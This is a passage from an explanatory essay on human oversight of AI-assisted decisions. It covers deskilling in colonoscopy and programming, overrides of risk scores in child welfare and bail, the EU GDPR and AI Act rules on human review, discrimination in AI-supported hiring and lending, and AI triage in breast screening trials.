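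Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study with the same title, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist with an aid might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which could benefit patients as long as the aid works. The point is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that endoscopists improved at anything else.

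Aviation offers an older example of a skill fading unevenly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising an instrument failure. If colonoscopy is similar, an endoscopist might handle the colonoscope as well as ever but become worse at searching for polyps. However, the study tested the pilots only once, so it can't show how well they had flown earlier in their careers.

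### Programmers who never learned the skill

The clearest evidence on whether AI use keeps people from learning a skill comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

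The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67% (p = 0.01), according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an AI's work. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

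The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
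| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those with no AI and were faster than every other group except those who had the AI write everything. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so this is weak evidence that asking for explanations is an easy remedy. Those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

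None of these programmers lost a skill, since they had never used Trio. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. Someone who uses the library every day might catch up in a week, or might keep delegating and never learn it.

### Scheduled unaided work

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off, in routine work or in simulation. In a second letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend unaided sessions for trainees. Neither letter includes a test of the idea.

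The colonoscopy studies give mixed, indirect evidence on whether frequent unaided work preserves skill. The Polish centres already had the aid off for 47% of procedures in the second period. If using the aid caused the fall in detection there, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. In Japan, where endoscopists also did many unaided procedures, detection did not decline over three years.

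Working unaided can also mean missing polyps. If an aid helps trainees as much as it did in Norway, they will find a polyp of 5 mm or more in about eight fewer patients per 100 when it is off. Practice on simulators or recorded videos avoids this. Experienced endoscopists who gain nothing from the aid lose little when it is off, but the clinic might then question whether they need it.

The right kind of practice depends on the problem. Someone who has lost a skill needs repetition, and a beginner needs to learn the task before relying on the aid. Someone who has become less attentive may gain little from more days without the aid unless they learn which polyps they miss.

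### Recurrent testing

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. This is sensible because a combined figure can hide a decline. Suppose a clinic detects adenomas in 28% of colonoscopies before it introduces an AI aid. If it then detects them in 36% of aided procedures and 22% of unaided ones, and does equal numbers of each, its overall rate rises slightly to 29% even though its unaided rate has fallen.

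An audit is more reliable for a clinic than for an individual. If an endoscopist with a true detection rate of 28% performs 100 unaided colonoscopies, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from 19% to 37% by chance. Pedersen and colleagues describe three of their six experienced endoscopists as "deskilled" and three as "upskilled", but most of those changes are small enough to be due to chance.

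A test with known answers would be more precise. A clinic could show each endoscopist the same 100 video clips every year, half of them containing a polyp, and count the polyps found. Because everyone would see the same cases, an unusual run of patients couldn't distort the result. The test would measure how well endoscopists recognize polyps, but not how thoroughly they move the camera, and they will probably concentrate harder than usual if they know they are being tested. It would therefore be better at detecting lost skill than relaxed attention, which the clinic would have to look for in recordings of ordinary procedures.

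### Feedback on how people use AI

A randomised experiment supports one remedy, which is for the AI assistant to give guidance by default and complete answers only on request. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions, a task far from professional work, with such an assistant and then take a test without it. The 704 participants included a group with no AI.

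Between exercises, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning, with a prompt to reflect on whether they understood the method. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer and raised the odds of success on the test by 51%, which would raise a 60% chance of answering a question correctly to about 69%. The researchers also tried a reward of 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 with an intermediate result from the AI, and 1 with the complete answer. They found no evidence that the reward changed behaviour or test scores.

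The alternative is to restrict the AI. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam. A version that gave hints instead of answers prevented this. But restrictions can discourage weaker learners, and people may get around them by opening another chatbot.

This kind of feedback would suit a coding assistant, which could tell a junior programmer that it had written nine of their last ten functions and suggest they write the next one alone. It suits colonoscopy less well because the boxes appear unprompted. A detection aid could instead wait a second or two before showing a box and record whether the endoscopist had already stopped to look. The endoscopist would then have a running count of polyps they spotted before the aid marked them, but some polyps might slip out of view during the delay.

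## Overriding risk scores about people, and the European law on human review

A child-welfare worker can't check a score for how likely a child is to enter foster care the way an endoscopist can check a marked polyp by looking at it, because the score predicts something that hasn't happened yet. The main argument for letting operators override such scores is that operators may have information the model lacks.

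Extra information improves on a risk score only if it is relevant and the operator gives it roughly the right weight. Suppose 100 families have the same score and 20 need help. A worker learns by phone that a violent parent has just moved back in with 30 of the families. If 15 of those 30 need help, compared with 5 of the other 70, the worker should investigate the 30 first. But if the worker picks 30 families because the callers sounded upset, and callers sound just as upset about safe families, only about 6 of the 30 will need help, which is no better than picking at random.

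### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them risk scores to help them decide. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied what the workers did when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong.

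The software uses county records to estimate the probability that the county will remove each child from home and the probability that someone will report the family again. It converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a "mandatory" label. The label is a strong suggestion to investigate, but the worker can override it with a supervisor's approval.

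The fault made the database return zeros for some facts about families. In an invented example, one child has a removal score of 9 and a re-report score of 12, and his brother has scores of 18 and 14. The worker should see the highest score, 18, and the label. If the database wrongly returns zero for the brother's earlier contacts with the county, his removal score might drop to 11, and the worker would see a 14 and no label. Most of the real errors were much smaller.

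| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was right or too high | About 30% |

Workers followed 57% of the mistaken labels. Automation bias doesn't explain all of these investigations, because workers investigated about 45% of all reports. A family whose removal score should have been 17 is also still a worrying case. The difference between 57% and 66% suggests that workers could tell, to a limited extent, which labels were wrong.

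Workers did better with scores that were too low. They investigated families that should have had the label about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. These investigations were usually worthwhile. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others.

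The workers had heard the calls and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct facts. They had also learned the job before the score existed, so people hired later might not do as well.

This is good evidence for letting operators see the original records, but weaker evidence that they have information a model lacks. The workers mostly compensated for missing data that the model was supposed to have. De-Arteaga and colleagues judged them against the score that the model should have produced, so the study can't show whether their overrides would improve on a correct score. Even a worker who never looked at the score would have investigated the families whose risk it underestimated more often, because those families' records were worse.

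The workers don't seem to have discovered the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed it if the screen had shown the facts behind each score, although they might then have trusted that summary and stopped opening the records. As in the heart-sound experiment, people can correct individual errors without realising that the system is broken. The county could find such faults more reliably by recalculating a sample of scores from the original records every week.

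### The problem of selective outcomes

The county knows what it found in the families it investigated, but not what it would have found in the others. Bail decisions have the same problem, because the court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases that person before trial.

In this invented example, a judge and an algorithm would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants.

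| Who would release them | Defendants | Missed a hearing or had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 8 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown |

The judge's releases led to 11 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's releases would have led to 8, plus an unknown number among the ten people whom only the algorithm would release. If that number is below three, the algorithm would have done better. A researcher could guess the number from released defendants with similar risk scores, but that would be unfair to the judge if the judge detained those ten for a good reason, such as threats against a witness.

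In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. In the city they studied, defendants went before whichever judge was working that shift, so judges on similar shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, so few of their defendants' outcomes were missing.

The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct is 14% for judges who release 80% of defendants and 15% for judges who release 90%, the trend reaches 16% at 100%. They repeated the calculation using only defendants with risk scores below a cutoff, to estimate misconduct if an algorithm released everyone below that cutoff.

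Finally, they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a lenient judge could look bad for releasing more people, even if the judge was excellent at telling who was risky.

### Bail judges who overrode the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. It suggested detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those suggestions and 12% of the suggestions to release.

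At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher with the judges' decisions than it would have been with the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing people at random. This is much less certain than the finding that judges did worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could be from about 40% to nearly all. The estimate relies on another one, that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the city released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it actually released. Taken literally, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people jailed would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a margin of error of about two points, so judges may not have been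 worse than chance on average.

Risk of misconduct is a fair standard for these judges because the law in this city allowed them to consider nothing else, though they may have had other good reasons to release someone, such as children at home. The results were similar across groups of defendants and when the researchers gave more weight to serious offences. New arrests are still an imperfect measure of crime, because they also depend on where the police patrol.

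A bigger limitation is that the judges could learn little about each defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm didn't use, but the judges rarely asked the defendant any questions. A judge who spent half an hour on each case might make better overrides.

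### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and weighed the facts it used similarly. The two groups did not differ detectably in experience, sex, race or political party. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only significant result among eight characteristics, so it could easily be chance.

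The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people with aggravating factors in the report, which did predict misconduct.

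The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After an unrelated defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, and the better ones on mental health, drug use and money. The better judges also used conditions such as drug treatment and supervision more, and cash bail less.

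These comparisons are suggestive at best. The researchers put judges in the better group if they had an estimated chance of roughly one in ten or more of outperforming the algorithm, so the group probably includes some who did not. On average, though, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half, so luck does not explain all of the differences between judges.

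A court could use this method to improve its judges' overrides by asking them to choose a reason for each override from a short list, then comparing outcomes for each reason. If detaining people without a telephone number did not reduce misconduct, the court could tell judges to stop doing it. That would be more useful than telling them to override less, because the better judges overrode just as often as the others.

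### When people and AI together beat either alone

The best judges met the stricter of the two standards of success by outperforming the algorithm alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines when this happens. The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

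The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The pair performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, but 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone when the person was better. One research team found both patterns using the same experimental design.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
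| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would explain the bird results, and why the average bail judge, who predicted misconduct less accurately than the algorithm, made the algorithm's decisions worse. But this is a hypothesis, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

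The type of task mattered too. Pairs lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, as bail judges and hotline workers do. They gained 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance.

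These experiments mostly used older AI systems. As AI improves, people working alone will outperform it on fewer tasks, so the favourable pattern may become rarer. In their later synthesis of experiments with generative AI, described earlier, Vaccaro and colleagues found the same overall pattern. More encouragingly, they also found that AI improved on people's unaided performance by more when it gave an explanation. However, they included only peer-reviewed experiments, and peer review is slow, so even this synthesis will provide little evidence about the latest models.

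### Automated decisions under the GDPR

European law often requires human involvement even if it makes decisions less accurate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its examples include automatic refusals of online credit applications.

Article 22 of the regulation, as quoted in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

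The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could have an employee click "refuse" whenever a credit score is low and say that the employee made the decision. The applicant might then lose the right to contest it under Article 22, even though the employee exercised no judgment.

The court considered a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but kept the details secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that, if that were right, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the lender would not be able to.

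The EU court ruled that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court noted that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* by the barristers' chambers Cloisters. The law firm Bristows adds in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the court treated Article 22 as a ban in principle, so people are protected without having to invoke it.

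This is a sensible way to close the loophole, since it takes into account what happens in practice as well as who has formal authority. But how often a lender follows the score, like any override rate, is weak evidence of whether its staff review cases properly. A court or regulator would learn more by asking what information the staff had, how long they spent on each case and what reasons they gave for overrides.

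### Automation bias in the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers human review before or during a decision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the July 2026 version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

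These duties have not started yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, toys and lifts, according to CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

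The Act is right to recognise automation bias, but awareness is a modest remedy. Training did not eliminate the bias in Skitka's flight simulations or among the physicians in Pakistan. Much also depends on working conditions. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't make an employer allow more than ten seconds per application. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that supply AI, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

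Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control. As with the exam proctors, the two people may make the same mistake.

Article 14 doesn't mention under-reliance, which a warning about automation bias might even encourage.

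### Hiring and lending professionals with fair and discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

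The researchers had 528 members of the public do two tasks. In one, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

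Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two of these people, as if hiring or lending, and earned money according to how one of the people they chose had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals mostly ignored the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

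The generic AI still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. Weak influence can have this effect because it always pushes in the same direction. If an AI recommended the man in each of 1,000 pairs of equally good applicants and people followed it 55% of the time, they would choose 550 men and 450 women, although no single decision would look like automation bias.

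The professionals' own preferences also affected their decisions, about as much with AI as without it. Like the exam proctors, they brought their own biases to the review, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of them, the interviewees said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

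Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI. This result may exaggerate how useful its advice was, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged. It was also reasonable to doubt that software could use someone's age and income to predict how well they do arithmetic.

The professionals saw nothing about the applicants that the generic AI hadn't used. The only facts they had that the fair AI lacked were gender and nationality, which they were not supposed to use. The experiment therefore shows how people override an AI when they have no useful extra information. Recruiters who meet the applicants might make better decisions, or they might only find more reasons to prefer people like themselves.

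Other people may also follow a biased AI more readily. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants choosing whom to interview mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions.

The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together, letting operators explain their overrides, and showing them data on their own biases. This makes sense because testing the AI alone would have missed the biases that the professionals added.

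### The case for and against required review

Critics of mandatory review argue that it doesn't work. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics, describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor suggestions, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The bail and Joint Research Centre studies suggest that people also override good advice for bad reasons. Ineffective review may be worse than none, because a company can use it to justify a system it would not dare to run unsupervised, and then blame the employee who approved the mistake.

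Defenders reply that review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who is refused a loan or loses a job should be able to ask a person for reasons, correct the record and hold somebody responsible, and a more accurate algorithm does not by itself make that possible.

Accountability does not automatically improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges followed suggestions to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before they faced re-election, but misconduct changed little. Following a suggestion may also protect judges by making them less accountable, since they can point to the algorithm if something goes wrong. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that suggestions to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly by changing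 the consequences judges faced for being lenient.

The argument about contesting decisions is stronger, because a complaint adds new information. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 applications, 100 of them because of errors in the applicants' records. An employee who reviews all 1,000 using the same records will probably find few of the errors. If 50 of those 100 applicants complain and send proof, the lender can correct up to 50 refusals by reviewing only the complaints. In Allegheny County the hotline workers could consult accurate records, but in a case like OQ's the applicant may be the only person who knows that the data are wrong.

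Complaints can't replace all other checks. Some of the remaining 50 applicants won't know they can complain or won't have time, and nobody complains about getting a loan by mistake. A right to contest also does little for a defendant who spends weeks in jail before anyone reconsiders the decision, or for a child whose family the county never visits.

The law could therefore require organisations to prove that any human review before a decision works, and to give people a real chance to contest the decision afterwards. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the AI Act to mandate tests of human oversight. A lender could run one by deliberately showing its staff some wrong scores, as happened by accident in Allegheny County. It could use old applications with known outcomes, and count how many wrong scores the staff correct and how many right ones they override. If the staff can't tell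 wrong scores from right ones, the lender should give them better information or more time before it claims that a person made the decision.

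## Using an AI score to decide how many people read a mammogram

Breast screening programmes can assign two radiologists, one, or none to read a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), whereas the legal question is usually whether a person reviewed a decision at all. Some programmes now use an AI score to decide how many radiologists to assign, which is a form of deferral.

### Ordinary double reading

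European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In Germany they read it independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist, and if the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests such as ultrasound.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in the German programme. For every 1,000 women, radiologists discussed about 118 mammograms and recalled 42 women. Ten women had a biopsy and six had cancer. Each mammogram was read twice, so finding six cancers took 2,000 readings, plus the discussions. Radiologists are scarce in many countries, which makes dropping the second reading attractive where it is least likely to find anything.

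### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI arm, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

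| Score | Radiologists | Suspicious areas marked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The manufacturer set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score. In the trial, only 7.2% got a score of 10. The researchers told radiologists to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously false.

The software hid its marks until the radiologist had finished reading, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. But radiologists could see the score from the start, and the researchers wanted it to influence them. A suspicious shadow is more likely to be cancer in a group where cancer is common, just as the clerk's flags were right more often when more invoices were faulty. A radiologist who knows the score can therefore be stricter with high-risk images and more relaxed with low-risk ones. However, the software may have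 given a high score because of the same shadow, and the radiologist would then be counting that evidence twice.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

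In the AI arm, radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. They still used their own judgment, recalling only 39% of the women in the top 1% of AI scores despite the instruction. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, radiologists had often adopted the AI's wrong ratings.

The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show which one accounts for the extra cancers found. Dropping the second reader probably didn't help by itself, so the gain more likely came from the marks, the scores or the instruction to recall. The benefit may also have grown with practice. Sánchez notes that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists in the AI arm found about 20% more cancers, a difference that was not quite significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI and came to trust it more, though chance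 could also explain the change.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have done harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without.

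The news site ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result is good evidence that programmes can avoid nearly half the readings without serious harm, but much weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers.

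Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI arm, but that arm had only 11 fewer cancers between that screening and the next. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at the next screening. Others might never have caused trouble, and finding those would have led to needless treatment. Most of the 76 were small invasive cancers, and the AI arm had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which is reassuring. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive. If the AI mainly finds dangerous cancers earlier, women in that arm should have fewer cancers at their next screening.

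Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They calculated it by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers. Finding 76 extra cancers would have raised sensitivity to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on preventing interval cancers.

### The PRAIM study in Germany

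PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, kept two radiologists for every mammogram. Software from the Berlin company Vara labelled the least suspicious 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

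| Stage, among 260,739 women in the AI group | Number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram suspicious enough for a warning | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist had passed it, so the warning appeared | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 | 48% |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Woman had cancer | 204 | 38% |

A warning appeared for about one woman in 117, and one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. That is a good result for a system that interrupts people, particularly compared with the red alerts in Kenya, which could interrupt nearly every second visit. Each mammogram had two readers, so the other reader might have caught some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues write would otherwise have been missed.

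Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 warnings. Nobody yet knows how many of those rejections were correct, because finding out takes two or three years of follow-up. If 2% of those women had cancer, the radiologists would have dismissed about 23 correct warnings.

The "normal" label may have led radiologists to miss some cancers, perhaps by making some of them look less carefully. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms labelled normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where they couldn't see the label, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. However, they recalled a slightly higher share of these women in the AI group, and the difference in cancers could be due to chance (p is about 0.06).

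### Why PRAIM's results need more caution

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| How mammograms entered the AI group | At random | By radiologists' choice of software |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with and without AI | 21 and 19 | 37 and 38 (adjusted) |
| Share of the extra cancers that were invasive | 70% | About 40% |

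In PRAIM, radiologists chose, for each mammogram, whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual one. A mammogram counted as AI-supported if either reader used Vara's. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the mammograms labelled normal, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. They had practical reasons, such as a missing zoom function, but the switching left the AI group with fewer suspicious mammograms than the control group.

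Eisemann and colleagues discovered this during the study and changed their analysis to adjust for which radiologists had read each mammogram and whether the AI had labelled it normal. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be in either group, because the groups are easiest to compare on those mammograms.

Before the adjustment, the AI group's cancer detection rate was about 8% higher and its recall rate was 16% higher. After it, the detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and the recall rate was 2.5% lower. Correcting for the known bias was right, but radiologists might also have switched viewers because of something in the image that the label didn't capture. The researchers checked for leftover bias by analysing a placebo in place of the AI, and found a difference of 0.8%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either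 way, so a moderate bias could remain.

PRAIM covered 12 sites, 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine, while MASAI had 16 radiologists and one make. In both studies, radiologists found more cancers with AI support. MASAI's estimate is more trustworthy for its own setting, and PRAIM's broader coverage gives some reason to expect a benefit elsewhere.

### A rule for when to leave out the person

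MASAI's scores decided between one reader and two. The same reasoning applies to the choice between one reader and none. A case should go through automatically if the expected cost of the machine's errors is lower than the cost of a review plus the expected cost of the errors that remain after it:

chance of error alone × cost of an error < cost of review + chance of error after review × cost of an error

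Suppose a miss costs 1,000 and a review costs 5, in any unit.

| Case | Error chance alone | Error chance after review | Cost if automated | Cost if reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Doubtful image | 3% | 1% | 30 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Doubtful image that people also find hard | 3% | 2.8% | 30 | 5 + 28 = 33 |

The rule favours automating the clear image and reviewing the first doubtful one. Moving the review terms to one side gives a simpler version:

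(chance of error alone − chance of error after review) × cost of an error < cost of review

With these costs, review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of error by more than half a percentage point. A high risk of error isn't enough to justify it. In the last row, the risk is as high as in the row above, but another look at the same image would barely lower it, so the woman would be better off with a different test.

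In PRAIM's AI group, readers found 20 cancers in the 154,891 mammograms labelled normal, or one per 7,745 women. If the two readings of each mammogram cost 10 euros in total, each of these cancers cost about 77,000 euros to find. The programme also recalled 94 women without cancer for each cancer found. A full calculation would include the cost of those recalls, and this would make automation look better.

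Whether 77,000 euros is too much depends on how much harm a later diagnosis does and how much society will pay to prevent it. The rule can't determine either, and a woman whose cancer the AI misses may not accept the average as a justification. But using the rule requires a programme to state how much it thinks a missed cancer costs.

### If the probabilities are wrong

The rule depends on small probabilities. For the clear image, automation stops being cheaper once the machine's chance of error exceeds 0.6%. If the software reports a 0.2% chance when the true chance is 0.8%, the programme will automate images it should review, and 100,000 of those images will produce 800 errors instead of the predicted 200.

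Calibration therefore matters most for the lowest scores, where it is also hardest to check. Among 1,000 images with a true error chance of 0.2%, a programme would expect two errors but could see none or five by chance.

A software update can also change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara. The older one, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but a programme that keeps its old threshold after an update is no longer applying the rule it tested. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM. New mammography machines or a younger screening population could have a similar effect, even without a software update.

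### If reviewers change

Estimates of the chance of error after review usually come from radiologists doing their ordinary work, but automation changes that work. If PRAIM's radiologists had not read the mammograms labelled normal, the cancer rate in the remaining mammograms would have been about 16 per 1,000, compared with 6 per 1,000 in the whole AI group. The radiologists might have missed fewer cancers because they saw cancer more often, or they might have recalled too many women.

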